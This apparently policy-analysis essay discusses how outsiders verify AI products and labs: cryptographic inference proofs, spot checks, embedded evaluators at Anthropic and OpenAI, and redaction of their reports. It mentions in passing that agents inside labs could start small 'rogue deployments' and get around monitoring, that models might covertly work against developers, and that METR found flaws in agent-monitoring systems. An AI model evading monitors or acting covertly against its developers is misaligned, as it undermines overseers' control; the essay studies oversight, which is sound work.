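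FlashProve's bigger limitation for deployment configurations is that it commits to the weights but not to the system prompt or tools. A long prompt with a list of tools could also easily exceed 1,024 tokens. Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress", and independent evaluators could use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves, but not to confirm the rest of the product.

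In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a design that includes the hidden prompts. Song is an independent researcher with no stated connection to Anthropic. The company commits to its weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then runs its ordinary software. Afterwards it proves that a random sample of the computation was correct. A reply generated with a different hidden prompt would fail, because the proof checks the prompt directly against the commitment.

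The sampling reduces the computing needed for proofs but allows other kinds of cheating. Under the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch large substitutions, such as a cheaper model, which would make nearly all of the computation wrong.

The number of samples needed depends on how many times the company can try to pass the check. If half of the computation is wrong, each sample has a one-in-two chance of missing the problem, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>. A company that picks its samples with a public formula could retry in private and publish only an attempt that passes. Even with 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, its chance of passing would be at most 2<sup>−41</sup>, or about one in two trillion. If an auditor picks the samples after the company has fixed its records,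 the company gets only one attempt, so 20 samples would leave it about a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

Song demonstrated the main proof on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, where it took 450 seconds of GPU time, and tested parts of the design on larger models. There is still no formal argument that the newest version hides everything it should. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also checks only a sample, which cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but weakens the guarantee.

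Proving only some replies would also reduce the computing needed. If an auditor picked one reply in 1,000 after the company had sent it, an overhead of 72 to 94 times would add 7% to 9% to the company's total computing, assuming replies are of similar length.

### Personalised prompts, experiments and remote tools

All these checks work best when a product has one configuration, but many products have thousands because the scaffold assembles a separate prompt for each customer. The company can commit to the program that assembles the prompts and to the pieces it uses, and log a hash of each finished prompt. An auditor with the program and the customer's data can then rebuild a prompt and check its hash, so the auditor may need personal data to check even one conversation.

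Companies also test changes on some of their users. Five simultaneous experiments, each with an old and a new version, produce up to 32 configurations. The company should commit to all of them and state what share of users gets each one. Otherwise, outsiders can easily miss an experiment. If an experiment covers 2% of users, an evaluator with 50 randomly assigned accounts has a 64% chance of having at least one account in it, and needs about 150 accounts to raise this to 95%. Even then, the evaluator might not notice any difference. A company may also exclude new accounts from its experiments, which would exclude most evaluators.

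Remote tools can change without the shop doing anything. A hash of the refund agent's payment tool covers its name, description and parameters, but not its code, which the payment company runs and can change at any time. Some remote tools also send the scaffold a new description whenever it connects, which changes the text the model reads. The shop can hash each description as it arrives and refuse to continue if it differs from the approved one. For the code, the shop has to rely on the tool's owner to offer fixed versions or announce changes. A search tool's results change constantly, and no commitment can cover them. Song excludes the truth of tool outputs from what FlashProve-Next proves.

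### Change notices, spot checks and retesting

Most deployers could start with much simpler measures. The easiest is a change notice, in which the company tells the evaluator whenever part of the tested configuration changes. If each part is hashed separately, the notice can identify which one changed without revealing its contents. Notices warn readers that an audit may be out of date, but they depend on the company being honest and keeping track of its own changes. They can also arrive too often to be useful, since coding agents like Qwen Code go through dozens of releases.

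Random spot checks depend less on the company's honesty. The auditor picks real requests at random, and the company has to produce the exact prompt, tools and settings used for each. If the company uses an undeclared configuration for a fraction *f* of requests, *k* checks have a 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup> chance of including at least one of those requests. Thirty checks have a 96% chance of finding a configuration used for 10% of requests, but only a 26% chance of finding one used for 1%.

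The company could falsify its records after learning which requests the auditor picked. To prevent this, it should publish a hash of each day's log before the auditor chooses. The auditor can also send some requests from ordinary accounts and later ask for the log entries for those requests.

A company could still write false prompts in the log from the start. *TOPLOC* describes how to detect this by storing a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each reply. A checker reruns the logged prompt and compares the fingerprints. In tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The checker needs the model's weights, so for a closed model the developer would have to run the check. If the developer and deployer are separate companies, the developer has less reason to cover up a changed prompt.

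A retesting trigger is an agreed event that requires a new test. Obvious triggers include a new model, a new tool, wider permissions and a looser filter, and the company should retest after any of these before release. A dangerous change can also look small. Grok's instruction to match the tone of a post probably wouldn't have been on anyone's list of dangerous edits. It therefore makes sense to run a short automated test after every change to the prompt or scaffold, and a full test if the results get noticeably worse.

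Short tests miss small declines. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77%, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate, an evaluator needs about 2,900 independent trials of each version. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce this number. Several small changes can also add up without any of them triggering a retest, so the evaluator should compare each new version with the one it last tested in full, not the one just before it. A fixed expiry date for the results, such as six months after the last full test, would cover changes outside the company's own configuration.

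Companies have their own reasons to adopt some of these checks. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a workshop on verification, notes that developers want to protect their models from insiders and tampering. xAI blamed an unauthorised prompt edit for Grok's "white genocide" posts in May 2025. An automatic comparison between the live prompt and an approved hash could have flagged the edit straight away, provided the person making it couldn't also change the approved hash.

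## Evaluators working on company premises

Hashes and spot checks let outsiders test a company's claims remotely. An evaluator on the company's premises can sit beside an engineer, inspect the configuration currently running, and leave without a copy. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both started hosting outside evaluators, on quite different terms. Both arrangements mainly cover how the companies train and use their models, not the products they sell.

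### From a reading room to a desk in the office

The simplest arrangement is a supervised reading room. The company puts the configuration on a computer with no network connection, in a room where phones and memory sticks are forbidden. The evaluator searches the files and takes handwritten notes while a staff member makes sure nobody photographs the screen. At the shop with the refund agent, an evaluator could read the payment tool's code in an afternoon and find out whether it checks each refund separately or adds up all the refunds on an order.

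An evaluator in a reading room can't send the agent emails, so the room suits questions the evaluator can answer from the text alone. The supervisor may notice which files the evaluator keeps going back to, and the company could use that information to prepare its explanations or quietly fix a line. It helps if the supervisor sits where they can see the evaluator's hands but not the screen.

If the evaluator works on a company laptop, the company can decide which programs it runs, turn off its USB ports and block uploads. The evaluator can then run the agent and read its code on the same machine. But the evaluator's notes are on that machine too, where the company could read or delete them.

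In a logged session, the evaluator connects to a company server from elsewhere and sees only an image of the remote screen, while the server records everything. The evaluator can still photograph the screen, so the recording serves mostly to deter leaks and to provide evidence if one occurs. It is also a complete record of what the evaluator suspected and when, so a neutral party could hold the recordings and open them only after a leak.

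An embedded evaluator has a desk, a company account and access to some internal systems for weeks or months. The evaluator can come across things that nobody would have thought to put in a reading room, such as an experiment on 2% of users or an engineer's complaint about a filter that keeps failing. The company takes a bigger risk, because the evaluator will also see many secrets unrelated to the audit.

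Evaluators remember what they read under any of these arrangements. Few could memorise a long system prompt, but anyone could remember that a rival's scaffold has a second model check every refund, so the company still needs a confidentiality agreement to cover what they remember.

### Source-code review in lawsuits

Courts have long had to let one company's experts read another's secrets. In American patent and trade-secret cases, the judge usually issues a protective order, which sets the rules for handling confidential evidence. The federal court for Northern California has a model order that puts source code on a secured computer without internet access, in a secured room, often at the office of the owner's lawyers. Reviewers can't copy the code to any device, but they can request paper copies of the limited portions they need for court filings. The owner may watch them, but only to check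 for unauthorized copying.

The model order also controls who reads the code. Each side must name its experts in advance, and the other side can object. People who read the most sensitive technical material may have to avoid working on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends.

Evaluators and companies could adopt most of these rules unchanged. The rule limiting what the supervisor may watch for is especially useful. But a protective order works because a judge can punish a company that hides a file from the other side. A company that has invited an evaluator can refuse to show a file without that risk.

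An expert in a lawsuit also has a fairly narrow question, such as whether a program uses a patented method, and can often answer it by reading the code. Many court orders don't let the expert run the code. That restriction would seriously handicap someone auditing an AI product, since few people would have predicted Grok's antisemitic posts from reading its instructions. The expert also reports to a court, which can hear secrets in closed session, while an evaluator usually wants to tell the public something about the findings.

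### Resident bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps full-time examiners at the largest national banks. They can demand any record and question staff under oath, and the regulator can fine a bank and order it to change its practices. A senior examiner generally has to wait a year before working for a bank he or she oversaw.

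An embedded AI evaluator has none of these powers. The company picks the evaluator, can end the arrangement, and doesn't have to follow any recommendation. The evaluator is better off in one respect, because bank examiners' reports are confidential and even the bank may not publish them. Since evaluators can't rely on the law to get a problem fixed, as examiners can, they have to rely largely on public embarrassment. The right to publish therefore matters much more for evaluators than for examiners.

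### Anthropic and METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes their access to internal tools and systems as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. In a similar but smaller earlier exercise, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal agent-monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

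Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind the company's safety decisions could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators and has them publish evidence and conclusions. The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

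Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. This makes some sense, because a specialist who tests whether a model can help make a virus has little need for access to systems across the whole company. But readers can't tell from the term "independent evaluator" which kind of access an evaluator had.

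Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On-site work is hard to repeat because another evaluator can't rerun a test that depended on six people's accounts inside Anthropic. An evaluator could leave its test scripts and a hash of the tested configuration with the company so that a later team could try to repeat the test.

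METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months, and Transluce a team for six weeks.

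*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work. In the table, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
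| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then probably a second test of its monitors | For the first assessment, checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
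| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |

Unlike the others, Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but it shouldn't count as an audit.

Transluce's evaluators work in a secure environment at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI provides devices and a workspace and covers the cost of computing. Transluce accepts no payment. It can run some of its own tools and tests on the models, and it can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

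OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, its general rules for outside contractors, let the company run ad hoc security checks on a supplier's staff. OpenAI also calls outside testers "suppliers" in its contracts with them, so these rules may well apply to embedded evaluators.

Transluce has to take disputes over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. A company that wanted to reassure the public could instead have such disputes settled by an outside arbitrator bound by the same duty of confidentiality as the evaluator.

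OpenAI's protocols also include what it calls employee attestation. For example, if an engineer mentions to someone from Apollo Research that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Employee attestation is unrelated to the signed hardware reports that enclaves produce.

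This rule keeps evaluators from publishing office gossip as a finding, which is fair to both the company and the engineer. It also makes access to logs much more valuable, because an evaluator with the logs doesn't need OpenAI's confirmation.

OpenAI requires conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These matter more for embedded evaluators than for people who only use a test endpoint, because someone who has spent four months in the office will have learned a lot about the company's plans.

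### Whether anyone is looking at the products

None of these arrangements is aimed at the system prompts, tools and scaffolds of public products. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". It offers evaluators source code, which could include a scaffold, but only where an assessment needs it. METR's staff have broad enough access at Anthropic that they could probably read the confidential parts of a product's configuration if they had a reason to, but the published purpose of that access is to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices.

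The evaluators themselves pushed for this focus. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before any customer used it. Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

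The argument about controls also applies to products. A filter, a payment limit or a list of permitted tools is a control around a model, and a company can get any of them wrong. Evaluators who already have desks and accounts at the company could check some of these controls with little extra work. For example, METR's staff could pick a hundred recent Claude Code requests at random and compare each prompt with the one Anthropic's testers used. This check might have revealed the mismatch between Claude Code builds in April 2026. The evaluators would first need a way to remove users' data.

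Evaluators working on a developer's premises would still learn little about products that other companies build on its models. For example, someone would have to visit the shop to examine its refund agent.

### The dispute over scope

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but points out that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce doesn't dispute this, and describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly true, but suspects that OpenAI is walking back Altman's stronger pledge.

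In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the evaluators' access is very narrow. She said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

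OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

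The restriction on employees seems the most damaging of these limits because someone who wants to warn an evaluator about a problem would have to tell the company first. OpenAI's recent dismissals may already have made staff nervous. Slack is a harder case because its messages would show an evaluator which settings people worry about, but they also contain personal matters and secrets from unrelated projects. OpenAI could give evaluators access to only the channels of the teams under assessment.

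By early December Apollo Research had also complained. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had said earlier that the terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that it might be unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI said the pilot would include models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing.

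Apollo plans to draw much broader conclusions than the access Meinke describes can support. One of the four claims it set out to test is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. To support that claim, an evaluator would need records from most of OpenAI's internal use, or at least a random sample of them. Data from part of one training run can't support it, so either OpenAI has to widen the access or Apollo has to narrow the claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

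Starting small has some merit, because a company that has never hosted outsiders will make mistakes with permissions, and it is better to make them when only six people and one training run are involved. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. If that assessment is as narrow as the pilot, OpenAI's explanation will look much weaker.

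### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly says it is not. Gyges wrote the post in response to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors and published it a month before Anthropic announced its terms.

Gyges's most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

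METR also has financial ties to AI companies, though these are less direct. It refuses their cash but accepts model credits, which Gyges points out are worth a great deal. It also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, the research organisation. Coefficient Giving had funded that programme, and Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected Coefficient's money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

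Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also remove METR at any time, while a bank can't opt out of supervision.

The last point is the strongest, because better conduct by METR can't fix it. An evaluator who knows that a harsh report could end its access has a reason to soften the report, even if nobody threatens it. The point about size is weaker, because six people can check a specific claim, such as whether the prompt in use is the one Anthropic tested, even though thirty-five can't supervise a whole company.

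The personal ties are a problem even though METR disclosed them. Still, METR was open in its November report about how much Anthropic had redacted, which one wouldn't expect from an evaluator that only wanted to please its host. According to NPR, the report also raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

Some improvements wouldn't require a new law. Anthropic could commit to a fixed term during which it could remove METR only for a security breach. It could also give the same access to a second organisation with different funders. It is harder to judge whether payment alone is a problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors whatever they find, and some decline. Banks also pay fees for their own supervision, but American banks can change regulators by switching between national and state charters, which gives a regulator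 that depends on those fees a reason to be lenient. An evaluator has much the same reason to be lenient when an AI company both picks and pays it.

### What a small deployer could afford

The shop with the refund agent can't host six people for four months. That is 24 person-months of work, which would cost $360,000 at $15,000 per person per month, excluding computing. A small company's engineers would also spend a large share of their time answering questions.

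The shop doesn't need to host anyone for that long. Suppose its scaffold has 10,000 lines of code and a reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour. The review would take about 33 hours and cost roughly $6,700 at $200 an hour. The system prompt and tool descriptions might add a morning. The same reviewer would need nearly 1,700 hours for a scaffold the size of Claude Code's.

The reading room could be a meeting room at the shop's law firm, with an ordinary laptop that has never been online. The reviewer would spend most of a week there and then use a test endpoint to check anything that looked suspicious. If the shop hashes each part of its configuration separately, then on the next visit the reviewer only has to read the parts that have changed. A shop that bought its scaffold from a supplier could share the cost of reviewing it with the supplier's other customers, because one visit to the supplier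 would cover the code they share. Each shop would then need a review only of its own prompt, tools and settings.

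## Staged disclosure of configurations and findings

An evaluator who has spent a week reading a company's code knows things the company won't want in a public report. Staged disclosure still lets the evaluator publish part of what they found, either by giving some audiences more detail than others or by giving the same audience more over time. AI companies and evaluators already do both, mostly in reports about models rather than products.

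### Different versions for different readers

The evaluator usually sees the most, a regulator or a committee of the company's board gets the full report, and the public gets a version without the confidential details. Transluce will work this way at OpenAI, where the board's safety committee gets everything and OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report.

An evaluator may even need separate versions of a report for its own staff. After its three-week exercise attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR (2026) gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some METR employees. The public got a short account, which says that some of the flaws METR found are now patched.

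The shop could do much the same. If a reviewer finds that the refund agent can send $150 twice for one order, the shop needs the exact steps, and the payment company may too. Customers only need to know that the agent could exceed its limit and whether the shop has fixed the problem.

Staged disclosure sometimes leaves out the audience between the evaluators and the public. In November 2026 the House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full version of a heavily redacted METR report. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that would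 read it in private.

Byrne seems right about this, since members of parliament don't build rival models. Anthropic could still worry about leaks. Parliamentary privilege protects MPs from lawsuits over what they say in Parliament, so a confidentiality agreement would protect Anthropic less than usual. A supervised reading room would reduce that risk while still letting the committee see more than the public version.

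### Waiting for a fix, a new version or a date

A report about a flaw is most useful to attackers before the company fixes it. Security researchers therefore usually tell the company first and publish later, often after a fixed period such as 90 days. Without a deadline, a company could keep the finding secret by never fixing the flaw.

When an evaluator publishes findings after a fix, readers may have only the company's word that the problem was fixed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions that in an exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. An evaluator who plans to wait for a fix should also ask for the access needed to test it.

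A product change can also trigger disclosure. When the shop replaces its system prompt, it could publish the old one. But new prompts tend to keep most of the old text, so it would first have to remove any sensitive passages still in use. A filter threshold should stay secret until the shop retires the filter.

OpenAI can ask its embedded evaluators to delay publication as well as to redact. A delay does more damage when the subject is changing quickly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research at the company much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor". The private wording became public only in November.

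The two versions are consistent, and the private one also described the estimate as more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version would have been surprised by how close the estimate was to two. Brinsa argues that such delays matter because they use up the time outsiders have to respond.

An evaluator who has to withhold a report can at least publish a hash of the full text, to show later that the report hasn't changed since.

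### System prompts that companies publish

Anthropic and xAI publish some of their system prompts, which are one part of the configuration, instead of disclosing them in stages. Anthropic posts the prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps alongside its release notes. xAI started posting Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after the bot's replies about "white genocide".

Both sets of published prompts leave things out, such as Claude's tool descriptions and the code upstream of Grok's prompt. They also don't cover products that other companies build on the same models, and publishing a prompt doesn't prove that it is the one in use.

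Publishing Grok's configuration didn't prevent its antisemitic posts, but it did help outsiders investigate them. In July 2025 they spotted a line about "politically incorrect" claims that xAI had left out of its explanation for the posts.

There seems to be no clear case of harm from publishing these prompts so far. Such harm would be hard to detect, since an attacker has no reason to mention where the text came from and could often have extracted it anyway. A deployer whose product is mostly a long specialist prompt on a rented model has more to lose from copying than Anthropic or xAI does, and could reasonably show its prompt only to evaluators.

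### Who controls the text

Evaluators' right to publish varies a lot, even between reports by METR on the same company:

| Work | What the company could do | What METR has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the post | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary | METR signed off the final text |
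| Review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto or redact the review | No redactions; minor edits |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's legal and communications teams both had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions about risk alone. METR considers such checks reasonable, and they are, but they look like a job for lawyers and engineers, whereas a communications team exists to protect the company's reputation. An informal understanding also gives an evaluator little protection if the company stops honouring it.

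According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have stopped publication of the October review entirely but removed nothing from it. A few weeks later, it removed a great deal from METR's report on research speed. The most likely explanation is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team had spent weeks with company data and staff. Evaluators with more access produce reports with more to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's openness.

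The terms that Anthropic announced in October gave it no veto and allowed only narrow redactions, but the November redactions are hard to call narrow. METR had started that work in August, before the announcement, so the terms may not have applied to it. Either way, the contract should define "narrow", for example by listing protected subjects or requiring the company to justify each cut.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce keeps editorial control but can't publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is much cruder than redaction because it withholds a finding whether or not the finding contains a secret. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If that model deceives people more than the released ones do, Transluce will report this to the board's committee but can't publish it.

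### METR's report on Anthropic

The November report examined how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, and how much of that speedup is due to AI. METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

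METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Readers can follow part of the reasoning. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could defend an estimate well below two.

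METR also had evidence that readers can't see, which it says included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods rather than more computing), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of this evidence could be read in several ways, and METR writes that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Brinsa reports that METR's team wasn't unanimous. A second opinion would help most with ambiguous evidence like this, but outsiders can't give one because of the redactions.

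Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, because if fast AI progress is dangerous, helping rivals go faster harms everyone, not only Anthropic. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any interesting fact about how it trains its models, and outsiders can't tell whether the reason applied to each item withheld. Byrne took the argument as further evidence that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

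The terms did let METR publish unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

The November report has no finding on how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped that planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion that could be redacted. Readers know about the check only because METR mentioned it, so an evaluator's contract should protect the right to report abandoned tests.

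### The spring report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* looks much more open. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them hard to shut down. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

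METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could use in the public report. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, but they had no right to approve it.

The subject matter probably explains much of the difference from November. A competitor learns far more from hearing which research methods are working than from hearing that a company's agents could get around its monitoring. METR could also rely on its own tests of the models, and the companies could ask it to anonymize facts, which isn't possible in a report about one company.

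An audit of a deployment configuration should usually be closer to the spring case. The evaluator of the refund agent can publish how many malicious emails worked with the real prompt and with a neutral one, without quoting the real prompt. If the explanation quotes a line from the prompt, the shop might want to redact the explanation, but the result would still be valid without it.

The spring report was also less open than its redaction statement suggests. The companies removed some interesting supporting details that METR judged not important enough to mention. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to stay on good terms with the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little to do with its main question. Any company could also have withdrawn secretly, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took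 part and left.

### Keeping a redacted report honest

METR's main safeguard is a statement of whether the company redacted anything and whether the conclusions depend on the redacted material. These statements are clearly useful, since they show that the spring and November reports were not equally complete, which a casual reader could have missed. But the evaluator decides what counts as important, and has some reason to be generous to a company it hopes to work with again. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

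Readers can judge redactions better when they have a list of what was removed. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the cuts in a forum comment: details of a questionnaire that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Readers can tell from this list that the cuts probably didn't hide a dangerous result. The list for the November report is less reassuring, because the missing items are central to the question. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

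The evaluator can also judge the redactions in a company's own report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses how much Anthropic cut, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the company. METR also persuaded Anthropic to add a summary of some of the cut material about how its models differed. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could see that the rest of the text was intact.

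METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same tests to five redacted passages about Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought all five redactions were justified, though it objected to one label and said Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside. Readers who can't see the passages could not hope for much more than this.

A company can avoid this scrutiny by leaving details out from the start. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, it found no marked redactions to comment on, but the report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR didn't assess whether leaving out the rest was appropriate. An audit of a configuration could have the same gap if the company describes its scaffold in a page of prose without showing the code. The evaluator should therefore list any evidence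 it asked for and didn't get, as well as any redactions.

Apollo Research and Transluce have secured the right to describe the limits on their work at OpenAI. Transluce will do so using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for reporting an evaluator's working conditions. Apollo's staff have complained publicly about narrow access, months before the pilot is due to end. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. The dispute is now public while there is still time to widen the access. Readers would need to see the agreed scope to judge who is right, and both sides could publish it without revealing anything about OpenAI's models.

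### What readers still take on trust

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, sets a useful standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and disagree, rather than having to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing evidence also lets outsiders spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly. METR came fairly close to this standard in its Hugging Face report, which described its methods but left out the prompts and code. In November, by its own account, METR left readers relying on its judgement more than it would have liked.

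Cotra also wants evidence published so that companies can copy each other's safety methods, while Anthropic fears that rivals will copy its research methods. A company can often separate these two kinds of information. Details of how it monitors its agents would mostly help others improve safety, although they could also help an attacker, while estimates of algorithmic progress would mostly help others work faster. Facts that would help with both safety and speed are harder to handle, and at present the company alone decides whether to disclose them.

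Readers also have to trust conversations they can't see. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions during the Opus 4.6 review. METR withdrew one criticism after hearing why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, but the published review doesn't include the explanation. METR did report learning that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments had failed on 4% of them, so readers could decide for themselves how much that mattered.

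Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The precaution was sensible, but readers still can't check the parts of the work that rest on redacted evidence.

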